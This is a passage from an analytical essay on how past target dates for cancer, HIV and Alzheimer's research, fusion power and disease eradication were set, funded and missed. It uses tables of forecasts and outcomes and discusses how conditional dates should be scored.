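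NCI's plan assumed steady gains in treatment and much wider use of what doctors already knew, without relying on breakthroughs. For example, it called for adult smoking to fall from about 34% to 15%, and for 80% of women aged 40 to 70 to have annual breast examinations and mammograms. In 2000, about 23% of adults still smoked. The plan needed less discovery than the 1976 goal, but it depended on millions of people changing their habits, which NCI couldn't bring about by managing its own laboratories well.

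The American Cancer Society chose its goal in 1996 but measured progress from 1990, when the death rate was near its peak. American Cancer Society (2016) reports that the rate had fallen by 26% by 2015, about half the decline the society had aimed for. The society used an estimate for 2015, but the final data give the same figure. Progress varied greatly between cancers. Among men, death rates fell by 53% for prostate cancer, 47% for colorectal cancer and 45% for lung cancer. Among women, they fell by 44% for colorectal cancer and 39% for breast cancer, but only 8% for lung cancer. For all other cancers together, the declines were 13% among men and 17% among women.

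Andrew von Eschenbach, NCI's director, set the most ambitious goal. In February 2003, he told the institute's advisory board that he aimed "to eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015" (*NCI Director Sets A Goal*, The Cancer Letter, 2003). When board members questioned him that June, he said the expectation was not unrealistic (*NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015*, The Cancer Letter, 2003).

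In *2015*, an interview for NCI, Miller (2003) asked von Eschenbach why the 2015 goal was feasible. He said he meant eliminating some cancers and controlling the rest, so that people lived with them as they do with diabetes, rather than curing cancer. He argued that knowledge was growing exponentially, like a penny that doubles every day and is worth more than $5 million by day 30. As evidence, he cited the rise in the number of published cancer papers from about 130,000 by 1971 to almost 1.5 million.

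That increase amounts to three and a half doublings in 32 years, or one every nine years. At the same pace, the literature would grow only about 2.5-fold by 2015. The number of papers was also a poor measure of progress towards the goal, because the cancer death rate in 2003 was only 6% below its late-1970s average. The rate then fell much faster, dropping another 17% by 2015, but about 596,000 Americans still died of cancer that year.

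Less ambitious targets did better. Healthy People 2000, a federal programme of health goals, reached its target for the overall cancer death rate in 1995, five years early. The federal health department (HHS) then aimed to cut the rate by 21% between 1999 and 2010, but the country did not achieve this until 2016. *Meeting the Healthy People 2020 Objectives to Reduce Cancer Mortality* (Weir, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) describes the next targets, which were to cut the death rates for selected cancers by 10% to 15% between 2007 and 2020. The overall rate had already fallen by 17% by 2018. Officials can meet targets like these if the existing trend merely continues, so meeting one is little evidence that they could meet a date for a cure.

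### The 2022 goal and the latest death rates

The White House's *President Biden Reignites Cancer Moonshot to End Cancer as We Know It* (2022) set a goal of cutting the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least 50% within 25 years. The goal in its title, ending cancer as we know it, has no test for whether it has been met. The White House noted that the death rate had fallen by about 25% in the first 20 years of the century. That is a decline of about 1.4% a year, and halving the rate in 25 years requires a decline of 2.7% a year.

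The goal looked more plausible when President Biden announced it than it does now. *NCI study outlines opportunities to achieve President Biden’s Cancer Moonshot goal* reports that the cancer death rate fell by 2.3% a year between 2016 and 2019, which would produce a 44% cut by 2047. But the National Cancer Institute puts the average decline from 2019 to 2023 at 1.5% a year, which would produce a cut of only 31% over 25 years. HHS's *Reduce the overall cancer death rate* gives rates of 149.1 per 100,000 for 2018 and 139.4 for 2024, a decline of 1.1% a year. The country is well behind the pace it needs, although the pandemic may have disrupted diagnosis and treatment during this period, and 21 years remain.

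The 2024 death rate is 35% below the peak of 215.1 in 1991. American Cancer Society (2026) estimates that the decline had prevented 4.8 million deaths by 2023. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes the decline largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. The share of patients who survive for at least five years rose from 63% in the mid-1990s to 70% for those diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. Earlier diagnosis can raise that figure without anyone living longer, because the five years start sooner. But survival also doubled, from 17% to 35%, among patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body. Better treatment probably explains much of that gain.

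### The AIDS vaccine

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. She hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first American trial opened in August 1987, about 16 months later than she had hoped. People often remember her goal as a promise of a finished vaccine, which makes the failure look worse than it was.

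In May 1997, President Bill Clinton invoked Kennedy's Moon speech and called for an AIDS vaccine within a decade. In September 2007, four months after his deadline, researchers stopped a large trial of a leading candidate because it did not work. A trial in Thailand reported in 2009 that another vaccine regimen had reduced infections by about 31%, which was too little for general use. Researchers stopped a follow-up trial in South Africa in 2020 because it showed no benefit. Eighteen years after Clinton's deadline, regulators had still not licensed an HIV vaccine.

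Vaccines usually imitate a natural infection that the immune system can defeat, but almost nobody clears HIV without treatment. The virus inserts its genes into human cells and mutates so quickly that antibodies against one strain often fail against another. Researchers had identified the virus by 1984, but they still had to find out what kind of immune response would stop it.

### Alzheimer's disease by 2025

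In May 2012 the US government published a national plan whose first goal was to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease by 2025. Annual NIH spending on the disease and related dementias later grew more than sixfold, to over $3 billion.

By the end of 2025, nobody had shown that a drug could prevent Alzheimer's disease. The other half of the goal was to treat it effectively, but the plan gave no numerical test for "effectively", so whether that half was met is a matter of judgement. Lecanemab, which US regulators fully approved in 2023, removes a protein called amyloid from the brain. In its main trial it slowed decline by 27% over 18 months, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Some doctors doubt that patients would notice this difference, and the drug can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Lecanemab is the kind of progress the planners wanted, but patients who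 took it still got worse, so the goal is best judged as missed. Congress has extended the law behind the plan to 2035.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, with the goal of delivering 300 million doses of a safe and effective Covid-19 vaccine by January 2021. The fastest previous vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years to develop, so a forecaster who used earlier vaccines as the reference class would have given the date almost no chance. Regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later.

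The programme met the discovery part of the goal on time, but manufacturing was about three months late. Manufacturers had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, roughly a fifth of the 300 million target, and deliveries did not pass 300 million until about the end of April.

Scientists had made much of the discovery before Warp Speed began. They had learned from related coronaviruses that a vaccine should target the spike protein on the virus's surface, and how to hold that protein in the right shape. Other researchers had spent decades learning how to deliver genetic instructions to cells as messenger RNA. Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March, two months before the programme started.

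| | Covid-19 vaccine | HIV vaccine | Alzheimer's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural recovery | Most patients | Almost nobody | Nobody |
| Target for the product | Spike protein, known from related viruses | Surface protein that mutates rapidly | Amyloid, whose role scientists dispute |
| Length of a decisive trial | About four months | About three to six years | About three and a half years |

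Covid-19 vaccine trials were fast because so many people were catching the virus. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo. After 170 had fallen ill, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group, researchers could estimate the vaccine's efficacy at 95% (1 − 8/162). A cancer programme, by contrast, may wait a decade to learn whether an intervention reduces deaths.

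Warp Speed also had more than $10 billion and backed six vaccines using three technologies. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would have been 1 − (2/3)^6, or 91%. Their real chances were linked, because all six targeted the spike protein and a mistake about it could have made them all fail. The government paid companies to manufacture doses before the trials ended, accepting that it might have to throw them away. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but it had an advance order worth nearly $2 billion.

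Cancer and Alzheimer's programmes could copy the Covid-19 vaccine effort's funding and its pursuit of several approaches at once, but these helped in 2020 because scientists already had candidates that were likely to work. In that respect, the vaccine effort in May 2020 was more like the Apollo programme in 1961 than the War on Cancer in 1971.

### What the missed goals bought

Defenders of the War on Cancer point to the knowledge it produced. In statements collected by the Cancer History Project, Frank Rauscher, who directed the National Cancer Institute (NCI) from 1972 to 1976, said the identification of oncogenes, genes that can drive cancer when altered, was perhaps one of the programme's most important legacies. Arthur Upton, a later director, thought the growth in knowledge mattered most. The NCI adds that the Act established its programme of cancer centres and expanded its network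 for clinical trials. Rauscher and Upton were defending a programme they had run, but the benefits were real. For example, the breast cancer drug trastuzumab, which US regulators approved in 1998, blocks the product of an oncogene.

These benefits are harder to credit to a deadline, because the Act did not contain one. The 1976 date may have helped the campaigners win votes and money, but Nixon also supported a large programme without giving a date. Part of the later fall in deaths also had little to do with new discoveries, because the US Surgeon General had warned in 1964, seven years before the Act, that smoking caused lung cancer.

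Clinton's AIDS speech is a better example for defenders of dated promises. In it he announced a new vaccine research centre at NIH, where scientists later worked out how to stabilise coronavirus spike proteins and helped design Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. Researchers also tested several Covid-19 vaccines through clinical networks first built for HIV. These benefits may have been worth far more than the centre cost. But they came 13 years after Clinton's 2007 deadline and protected people against a different disease, so they did not help anyone who had counted on an AIDS vaccine by then.

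## Target dates for fusion power

A fusion power plant would run on the energy that light atomic nuclei release when they join. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It has to be hotter than about 50 million degrees, and at that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons. Most experiments hold the plasma in magnetic fields, usually inside a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak. Others use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so fast that it burns before it flies apart. An experiment reaches scientific breakeven when the fuel releases as much fusion energy as the heating system or lasers deliver to it. Engineering breakeven is much harder, because the plant must generate as much electricity as all its equipment uses. A commercial plant has to do several times better than that, run almost continuously, make its own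 tritium and sell electricity at a price customers will pay.

The physicist John Holdren compares the first two thresholds in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024). In late 2023 the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, produced 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds. This was a third of the 35 megawatts used to heat the plasma, so JET was a factor of three short of scientific breakeven. It was a factor of 70 short of engineering breakeven, because it drew about 500 megawatts of electricity and its fusion power could have generated only about seven.

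### Seventy years of forecasts

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that someone would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner "within the next two decades", as quoted by Gateway House, an Indian think tank. When reporters at the next conference asked how much longer it would take, he said "Twenty minus two", according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. Later forecasters rarely subtracted the time that had passed since an earlier forecast.

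*50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* (Temming) reprints David Rose's 1968 prediction that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that. In the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, the US Congress set a national goal of running a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. In 1990, a government panel moved the target to 2025 (Dean 2004, *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*).

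The table adds a plan from 1976 by ERDA, then the US energy research agency, and two later dates from a review by Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*

| Year | Forecaster | Goal | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | Controlled release of fusion energy | 1975 | 20 |
| 1968 | Rose | Power on the grid | 1993 to 2003 | 25 to 35 |
| 1976 | ERDA, with "aggressive" funding | Demonstration reactor | 1998 | 22 |
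| 1980 | US Congress | Demonstration plant | About 2000 | 20 |
| 1990 | US government panel | Demonstration plant | 2025 | 35 |
| 2012 | European fusion programme | Electricity from a demonstration plant | 2050 | 38 |
| 2021 | US National Academies | Pilot plant | 2040 | 19 |

The first five target dates have passed, and no fusion plant has supplied a grid. The target was 20 years away in 1955, 20 in 1980 and 19 in 2021, but further away in between. The interval is better described as roughly constant than as always exactly 30 years, the figure in the common joke about fusion.

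A list like this tends to over-represent bold forecasts, because people remember them. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009), a critical review, quotes a 1978 book's forecast of full commercial use by 2000, but also a 1991 text's forecast that there would be no usable fusion energy for some decades.

Takeda and colleagues collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 and fitted curves to each one's estimate of the years left until fusion power. The estimated wait was 19.3 years three decades before their review, 28.3 years two decades before, 27.8 years one decade before, and 17.8 years when they wrote. On these figures, the wait shrank by only 1.5 years in three decades, although they conclude that progress is accelerating.

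The data are also weak. At least a dozen of the publications only repeat the joke, and the straight-line trends are not statistically significant. One entry records the 1990 panel's target of 2025 as a forecast made in 2005, which shortens the wait from 35 years to 20. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away* notes that Takeda is also chief strategist of a fusion company. The shorter waits since about 2010 may reflect real progress or the optimism of new companies, and the review cannot separate the two.

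Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, remembers a different pattern from 60 years in the field. When research programmes were ten years old, the reactor was said to be ten years away, after 20 years it was said to be 20 years away, and so on. Bhabha's forecast does not fit this pattern. Turchi adds that engineers once told the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. Repeatedly missed dates are a reason to distrust the next date, but they do not show that the technology will never work.

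### The 1976 plan and the money

The strongest defence of fusion researchers is that they said how much money they needed to meet their target dates and did not get it. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) offered five funding plans, called Logics.

| Funding plan | First demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| I: steady research | Possibly never | Not given |
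| II: moderate growth | Early 21st century | 16.2 |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV: accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| V: maximum effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

A slower programme would save no money overall, because it would have to pay its staff and run its laboratories for longer. ERDA warned that under Logic I a practical system "might never be built".

A 1980 Act of Congress stated that money, not technical barriers, was limiting progress in magnetic fusion, and called for the budget to double within seven years. Its first milestone was to build a machine by 1990 with a burning plasma, which is a plasma kept hot largely by its own fusion reactions. The Department of Energy had opposed an earlier bill as unrealistically ambitious but considered this milestone reasonable, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). No magnetic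 machine had achieved a burning plasma by late 2026.

The budget fell instead of doubling. In 1978 dollars, Logic III needed $746 million for 1990, and even Logic II needed $613 million. The actual budget was $318 million, worth about $160 million in 1978 dollars because consumer prices had roughly doubled. That was around a fifth of what Logic III needed and a quarter of what Logic II needed. Congress then cut the budget from $365 million to $225 million between 1995 and 1997. The United States closed its largest tokamak, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), and never built a major successor.

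These cuts had little to do with results. Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion's History*, argues that outside events caused every major rise and fall in support. Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, calls the funding "sub-critical" and links it to the price of oil. Both men worked in fusion research, and Dean, who documents the shortfall, had chaired the committee that planned the 1976 programme, so all three may have been inclined to blame funding. But the public budget figures support their complaint.

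Some supporters go further. *What's the deal with fusion power?* (2016), a physics blog post, concludes that the 1976 prediction "was correct". But only one part of the prediction has been tested, the hedged claim that a reactor might never be built if there was too little money. The claim that spending $15.5 billion would get a reactor running in 1998 remains untested because nobody spent that money.

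### What physicists learned about plasma

ERDA's schedule depended on technical results as well as money. Under Logic III, it planned to review the physics and engineering of tokamaks in 1979. Good results would bring the demonstration reactor forward to 1995, disappointing ones would delay it to 2005, and poor ones would force planners to reassess the approach. If the results were fair, designers would immediately start work on a large new tokamak, to run by 1985.

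In 1979 they did not yet know two things that they would have needed for that design. Experiments in the early 1980s showed that a tokamak loses heat faster as operators heat it harder. As a rough rule, the time for which the plasma keeps its heat falls with the square root of the heating power:

heat stored = heating power × confinement time ∝ P × 1/√P = √P

Doubling the stored heat takes four times the heating power. In 1982, researchers at ASDEX, a German tokamak, unexpectedly found a state in which the plasma keeps its heat about twice as long. Most later designs, including the international reactor ITER, depend on this state.

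TFTR's designers aimed for scientific breakeven, but in 1994 the machine produced 10.7 megawatts of fusion power from about 40 megawatts of heating, or 27% of the heating power. JET reached 67% in 1997, still the record for a tokamak. A larger machine designed in 1979 would probably have fallen short too, or needed an expensive redesign.

So 1998 looks too early even with full funding. It is much harder to say by how much, because more money would also have paid for more experiments, and someone might have found the better state sooner. ERDA's plan included a reactor for testing materials under fusion neutrons, and nobody has built one. Holdren points out that these neutrons weaken most structural materials and make most metals intensely radioactive. He thinks the problems beyond breakeven are not much easier than breakeven itself. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) argues that a fusion "gold-rush"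 began to replace scientific research decades ago, when it was still far too early.

In 1955, physicists understood the nuclear reactions but had yet to discover how a hot plasma loses heat. Fusion looked like an engineering problem because the reactions were understood. Money could speed up research into heat loss, but it couldn't guarantee what researchers would find.

### The National Ignition Facility

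Laser fusion offers a partial test of the funding argument, because US nuclear weapons programmes funded it generously. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California has 192 laser beams and cost $3.5 billion. Its main scientific goal was ignition, which for NIF means that a pellet releases more fusion energy than the laser delivers to the target.

In 2004 Dean gave the expected date as around 2010. Engineers finished the machine in March 2009, and its managers then promised ignition by the end of 2012. In February 2012 one director thought breakeven was six to 18 months away, but in July government reviewers called the chance of ignition by the end of December "extremely low". National Geographic's *Fusion* (2012), which collects the managers' statements, suggests that they may have sounded so confident because their funding was due to run out that September.

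NIF achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The plan had allowed less than four years from the machine's completion, and ignition came almost ten years late, a slippage of about 260%. The laser worked, but the computer models had overestimated how well the fuel pellets would perform. Small flaws and uneven pressure spoiled the compression, and researchers spent a decade improving the pellets, the laser pulses and the metal cylinder around each pellet. They could keep trying because NIF was also useful for weapons research. A facility with no other purpose might have closed in 2012, and the project would then be recorded as a failure instead of a long delay.

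A fusion power plant was still a distant prospect after ignition. Holdren calculates that NIF's best shot, which yielded 8.6 megajoules in April 2025, could have generated about an eightieth of the electricity it used. NIF fires about two shots a day, whereas a power plant would need around ten a second.

### ITER

ITER, a tokamak under construction in France, grew out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building it together. Its designers want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will not generate electricity.

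| Schedule set | Start of operation | Full operation with deuterium and tritium |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | Early 2020s |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

ITER's members supply most of the parts instead of paying into a common budget, so a late component from one of them can hold up the rest. Sections of the vacuum vessel arrived with edges too uneven to weld as planned, and cracks appeared in cooling pipes. French nuclear regulators stopped part of the assembly in 2022, and the Covid-19 pandemic slowed the factories. Managers also decided to switch the inner wall from beryllium to tungsten.

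If ITER keeps to the 2024 schedule, it will start 18 years late on a ten-year plan, a slippage of 180%. Full operation is a fairer measure, because the managers now intend to start with a more complete machine than originally planned. In 2010, full operation was 17 years away, and it would now be 12 years late, a slippage of 71%, close to the 65% average for nuclear power plants. Most of the causes are also common in large construction projects. ITER has not yet tested whether its plasma will behave as designers expect, so almost none of its delay so far comes from the kind of uncertainty that held up NIF.

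### Private companies' dates

Private investors have since supplied much of the money that governments withheld. A chart in Paz-Soldan's article shows their total investment rising from about $1 billion in 2020 to roughly $7 billion in 2024. Several companies have promised results by dates well before those of any government programme. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (Manheimer, 2024) lists the earliest promises in the table.

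| Company | Goal | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tri Alpha (now TAE) | Working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020 | Missed |
| Lockheed | Prototype by 2019, commercial use by 2024 | Missed |
| Helion | Scientific breakeven by 2017 | Missed |
| Helion | Net electricity from its Polaris prototype as soon as 2024 | Missed, goal since reworded |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | SPARC tokamak running in 2025 | Missed, still under construction in August |
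| Helion | Electricity for Microsoft by 2028 | Not yet due |

Manheimer expects every fusion company to fail and chose promises that had already lapsed, so the table cannot be used to estimate a base rate. It does show that private money at stake has not made companies' dates reliable. Bold dates also help a company raise money, and investors who prefer early returns will tend to pick the most optimistic company.

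Helion's 2028 date comes from a 2023 contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from a plant called Orion, in Washington State. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that Helion used to predict that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028, but now promises only "initial operations" that year on its website, without defining them. One of Helion's directors said in the summer that Orion would not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and that the contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of that year. It is unclear whether Orion must also deliver electricity by then.

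Helion has also stopped promising that Polaris will produce more electricity than it consumes. It now aims to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while consuming far more electricity than it produced. Two physicists published papers in 2026 that question whether Helion's design can work, and Helion disputes their assumptions. Investors still backed the company, whose latest funding round had reached $500 million by September (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

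Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an MIT spinoff, is building SPARC in Massachusetts. It later moved its target for scientific breakeven to 2027. Its chief executive described SPARC as "about 80% complete" in Trabish (2026), *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*. SPARC's magnets are stronger than ITER's, so the machine can be much smaller, but it otherwise relies on well-studied tokamak physics. That makes its date more credible than Helion's, although the last fifth of the work includes assembly and testing, the stages at which the James Webb Space Telescope ran into trouble. SPARC will not produce electricity even if it succeeds in 2027, and Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050.

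### Scoring a conditional date

ERDA's forecast had the form "in 22 years if funded at this level". If that funding never comes, the forecast is void and counts as neither a success nor a miss. Nobody built the reactor, but counting that as a miss would blame the physicists for a decision by Congress.

A forecaster who wants to know whether fusion will arrive by a certain date still has to allow for the chance that the money won't. The two questions have different answers:

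P(on time) = P(funded) × P(on time if funded) + P(not funded) × P(on time if not funded)

Suppose someone in 1976 had given Logic III a 20% chance of being funded, a 50% chance of meeting its date with funding, and no chance without it. The chance of a reactor by 1998 would then have been 10%. An electricity company planning its supply would need the 10% figure, while Congress would need the 50% figure to decide whether to fund the plan. Logic III was not funded, so the lack of a reactor in 1998 is no evidence against the 50% figure.

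The 1990 panel's target is void for the same reason. The panel assumed a budget of $620 million by 1996, and the programme got $244 million. The goal in the 1980 Act counts as missed, however, because Congress set the date, controlled the budget, and withheld the money it had said the work needed.

The condition also has to be specific enough for an outsider to check. ERDA listed a budget for every year. Paz-Soldan writes that fusion will happen "if we fund this work seriously", but no failure could refute that, because he could always reply that the funding had not been serious enough. The US government now pays some fusion companies only when they reach agreed technical targets, so officials and companies have to write down in advance what counts as success. This makes those targets much easier to score than most of the dates fusion researchers have given since 1955.

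## Target dates for eradicating diseases

Eradicating a disease means ending its spread everywhere, so that countries can stop protecting people against it. The World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners have tried to eradicate smallpox, malaria, polio and Guinea worm disease. Each campaign began with tools that had already cleared the disease from some countries, a much better starting position than that of the search for an HIV vaccine. Only smallpox has been eradicated, and that campaign finished later than planned.

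In May 1955 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states set its policy, voted overwhelmingly for a campaign to eradicate malaria, as Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011) describe in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*. The campaign did not eradicate the disease. The same meeting rejected smallpox eradication as unrealistic, according to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter in a history of the smallpox campaign, but smallpox was later eradicated.

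### Smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, told the World Health Assembly that the world could eradicate smallpox within ten years. His delegation's draft resolution allowed only four to five years. Other delegates thought that schedule too optimistic, and the resolution that the Assembly passed in 1959 set no date. WHO estimated that vaccinating everyone in the affected areas would cost $97.7 million, but it budgeted only about $191,000 for smallpox in 1960. The disease was still common in 1968, when Zhdanov's ten years ran out. It lasted about nine years longer, a slippage of roughly 90%.

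The Assembly tried again in 1966, voting $2.4 million a year for an intensified programme that it proposed to finish within ten years of 1 January 1967. At the time, 10 to 15 million people a year were catching smallpox in 31 countries. *Lessons and Benefits*, another chapter of the same history, dates the last endemic case to 26 October 1977. The programme therefore missed its ten-year target by ten months, or 8%.

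In August 1976 health workers contained the last outbreak in Ethiopia, by then the only country where smallpox was endemic. But civil war drove refugees into Somalia, and they carried the virus with them. Without that spread, the eradication programme would have finished four months before its target date.

Smallpox was an unusually easy target. The virus had no animal host and no long-term human carriers. People who could pass it on had an obvious rash, so health workers could find them. The vaccine gave long-lasting protection and survived tropical heat, and a two-pronged needle made it easy to administer. Most industrialised countries and some poorer ones had already eliminated the disease, so there was little doubt that the vaccine could eradicate it.

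The programme still had to learn how best to use it. WHO's original plan was to vaccinate 80% of the population in every affected country. The reasoning behind such thresholds is that an infection dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. If one patient would infect R₀ other people in a population without any immunity, the share who must be immune is:

threshold = 1 − 1/R₀

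For an R₀ of 5, within the usual range of estimates for smallpox, the herd immunity threshold is 80%. But a country can vaccinate 80% of its people and still have whole villages where nobody is vaccinated, and the virus can keep circulating among them.

Teams in western and central Africa soon found that smallpox spread more slowly than most experts had thought. They could stop an outbreak by detecting it quickly and vaccinating the people around it, without first vaccinating 80% of the country's population. Within two years, 17 of the 21 countries in the region's programme were free of smallpox. Zhdanov's 1958 report had recommended a similar method, long used in England, but the resolutions left it out. Many senior officials had underestimated how much the programme's staff still had to learn about the disease, believing that the programme needed only good managers and enough vaccine. The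 ten-year plan left enough time for that learning.

### Malaria

The malaria campaign relied on spraying the inside walls of houses with the insecticide DDT to kill the mosquitoes that carry the parasite. Each country was to follow a schedule counted from its own start, so there was no single worldwide date. A UNICEF official described the schedule as four or five years of eradication work and three years of consolidation, so a country that began in 1956 could expect to finish by about 1964.

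Mosquitoes resistant to DDT had appeared in Greece in 1951. WHO's director-general wanted to eradicate malaria before resistance spread and made the insecticide useless (Litsios, 2020, *The World Health Organization's changing goals and expectations concerning malaria, 1948-2019*).

WHO's planners assumed they knew everything they needed to know. They discouraged local changes to the plan and considered further research unnecessary. But nobody knew how to eliminate malaria from tropical Africa, an objection delegates had raised in 1955, and the planners did not know how to organise a search for the last few cases. By the mid-1960s, mosquitoes in southern Mexico were avoiding the sprayed walls, and the parasite had become resistant to chloroquine, the main drug, in parts of Asia and South America.

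Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, had been the campaign's model country. It reported only 17 cases in 1963, but malaria returned after it stopped spraying, with more than half a million cases in 1969. On 24 July that year, the World Health Assembly adopted the resolution *Re-examination of the Global Strategy of Malaria Eradication* (1969), accepting that some countries could not eradicate malaria in the near future and should try to control it instead. The Assembly kept eradication as the ultimate goal but set no schedule for it.

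The campaign eliminated malaria permanently from many regions, but Nájera and colleagues note that most of these already had effective control programmes, so success was most likely there.

In 2015 the Assembly adopted a new, less ambitious strategy, which aimed to cut the rate of new cases by 90% by 2030, with interim milestones. The table compares these milestones with the rates in WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025), whose data run to 2024.

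| Year | Planned cut from 2015 | Rate required (cases per 1,000 people at risk) | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Starting point | – | 59 |
| 2020 | 40% | 35 | About 60 |
| 2025 | 75% | 15 | 64 in 2024 |
| 2030 | 90% | 6 | Not yet due |

The malaria case rate has risen since WHO's strategy began. It would have had to fall by 77% in one year to meet the 2025 milestone, and by about a third every year from 2024 onwards to meet the 2030 target. Deaths have fallen slightly, from 14.9 to 13.8 per 100,000 people at risk, but WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) gives the target as 4.5. When WHO revised the strategy in 2021, it changed some methods but kept every target.

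Malaria programmes received $3.9 billion in 2024, 42% of the $9.3 billion a year that the strategy called for by 2025. Despite this shortfall, the 2025 milestone counts as missed, because the governments that adopted it also controlled much of the funding. The fusion goal that the US Congress set in 1980 counts as missed for the same reason.

The strategy has been more successful at eliminating malaria from individual countries. WHO certified Cabo Verde, Egypt, Georgia, Suriname and Timor-Leste as malaria-free in 2024 and 2025. These countries had few cases left, whereas about 95% of malaria deaths occur in WHO's African region. According to the African Union's *2025 Africa Malaria Progress Report* (2026), only three member states were on track to meet the continent's own 2025 targets.

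### Polio

In 1988, when polio was paralysing about 350,000 people a year, the World Health Assembly set out to eradicate it by the end of 2000. Shortly before that date, WHO and its partners announced a new deadline of 2005 (Lewis, *Polio Eradication Goal Extended*). Several more deadlines followed. Some of the later dates are for certification, which comes years after the last case because inspectors must first be confident that the virus has gone.

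| Target year | Goal | Wild polio cases that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Eradication | 719 |
| 2005 | Eradication | 1,979 |
| 2012 | End of transmission | 223 |
| 2014 | End of transmission | 359 |
| 2018 | Certification | 33 |
| 2023 | Certification | 12 |
| 2026 | Certification | At least 10 by late November |
| 2027 | Certification | Not yet due |

The campaign seemed very close to success in 2021. The 2024 extension of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Polio eradication strategy 2022-2026* reports only three cases between February 2021 and April 2022 in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the last two endemic countries. But the virus survived in areas that vaccinators could not reliably reach. In 2024 it paralysed 74 people in Pakistan and 25 in Afghanistan, and the initiative postponed certification from 2026 to the end of 2027.

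That date can no longer be met. *Pakistan eyes polio-free status by 2029-30* (Abbasi, 2026) reports 31 cases in Pakistan in 2025 and ten more by late November 2026. WHO requires at least three years without transmission across a whole region, so the earliest possible date is the end of 2029, even if the virus stops spreading this month.

Polio is harder to find than smallpox because most infections cause no obvious symptoms. Only about one in 200 leads to paralysis, so the three cases of 2021–22 may have reflected about 600 infections. By the time one child is paralysed, the virus may have spread through a district, so health workers test sewage for it and repeatedly vaccinate millions of children, rather than only the people around each patient.

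The oral polio vaccine can also cause outbreaks, because it contains a weakened live virus that can spread among unvaccinated children and occasionally regain the ability to paralyse. In 2016 the campaign withdrew the type 2 component, which was causing most of these outbreaks, but the outbreaks that followed were larger than it had expected. The campaign now aims to certify the end of the type 2 variant by 2029. It has eradicated two of the three types of wild virus, so the vaccine works where enough children receive it.

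### Guinea worm

People catch Guinea worm disease by drinking water that contains infected water fleas. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long emerges through a painful blister. Patients often put the affected limb in water to relieve the burning, and the worm then releases larvae that restart the cycle. There is no vaccine or drug, but villagers can block transmission by filtering drinking water and keeping patients out of ponds. A ten-year campaign had eliminated the disease from the Soviet Union's Central Asian republics by 1932.

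Guinea worm disease affected about 3.5 million people in 21 countries in 1986. African health ministers agreed in 1988 to eradicate it by the end of 1995, according to *Guinea Worm*, a timeline from the Carter Center, the charity that leads the campaign. The World Health Assembly endorsed this date in 1991. KFF's *WHO Moves Guinea Worm Target Eradication Date To 2030* repeats a press account that wrongly gives 1991 as the first deadline.

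In 1995, the target year for eradicating Guinea worm, there were still about 130,000 cases, a 96% reduction. There were 3,190 cases in 2009, the next target year, and 22 in 2015, the target year after that. Chad had reported no cases for about a decade when the disease reappeared there in 2010, and two years later investigators found the same worm in large numbers of dogs, a problem the campaign's founders had not foreseen. The dogs may have become infected by eating raw fish or frogs, in which case giving people water filters would not protect the dogs.

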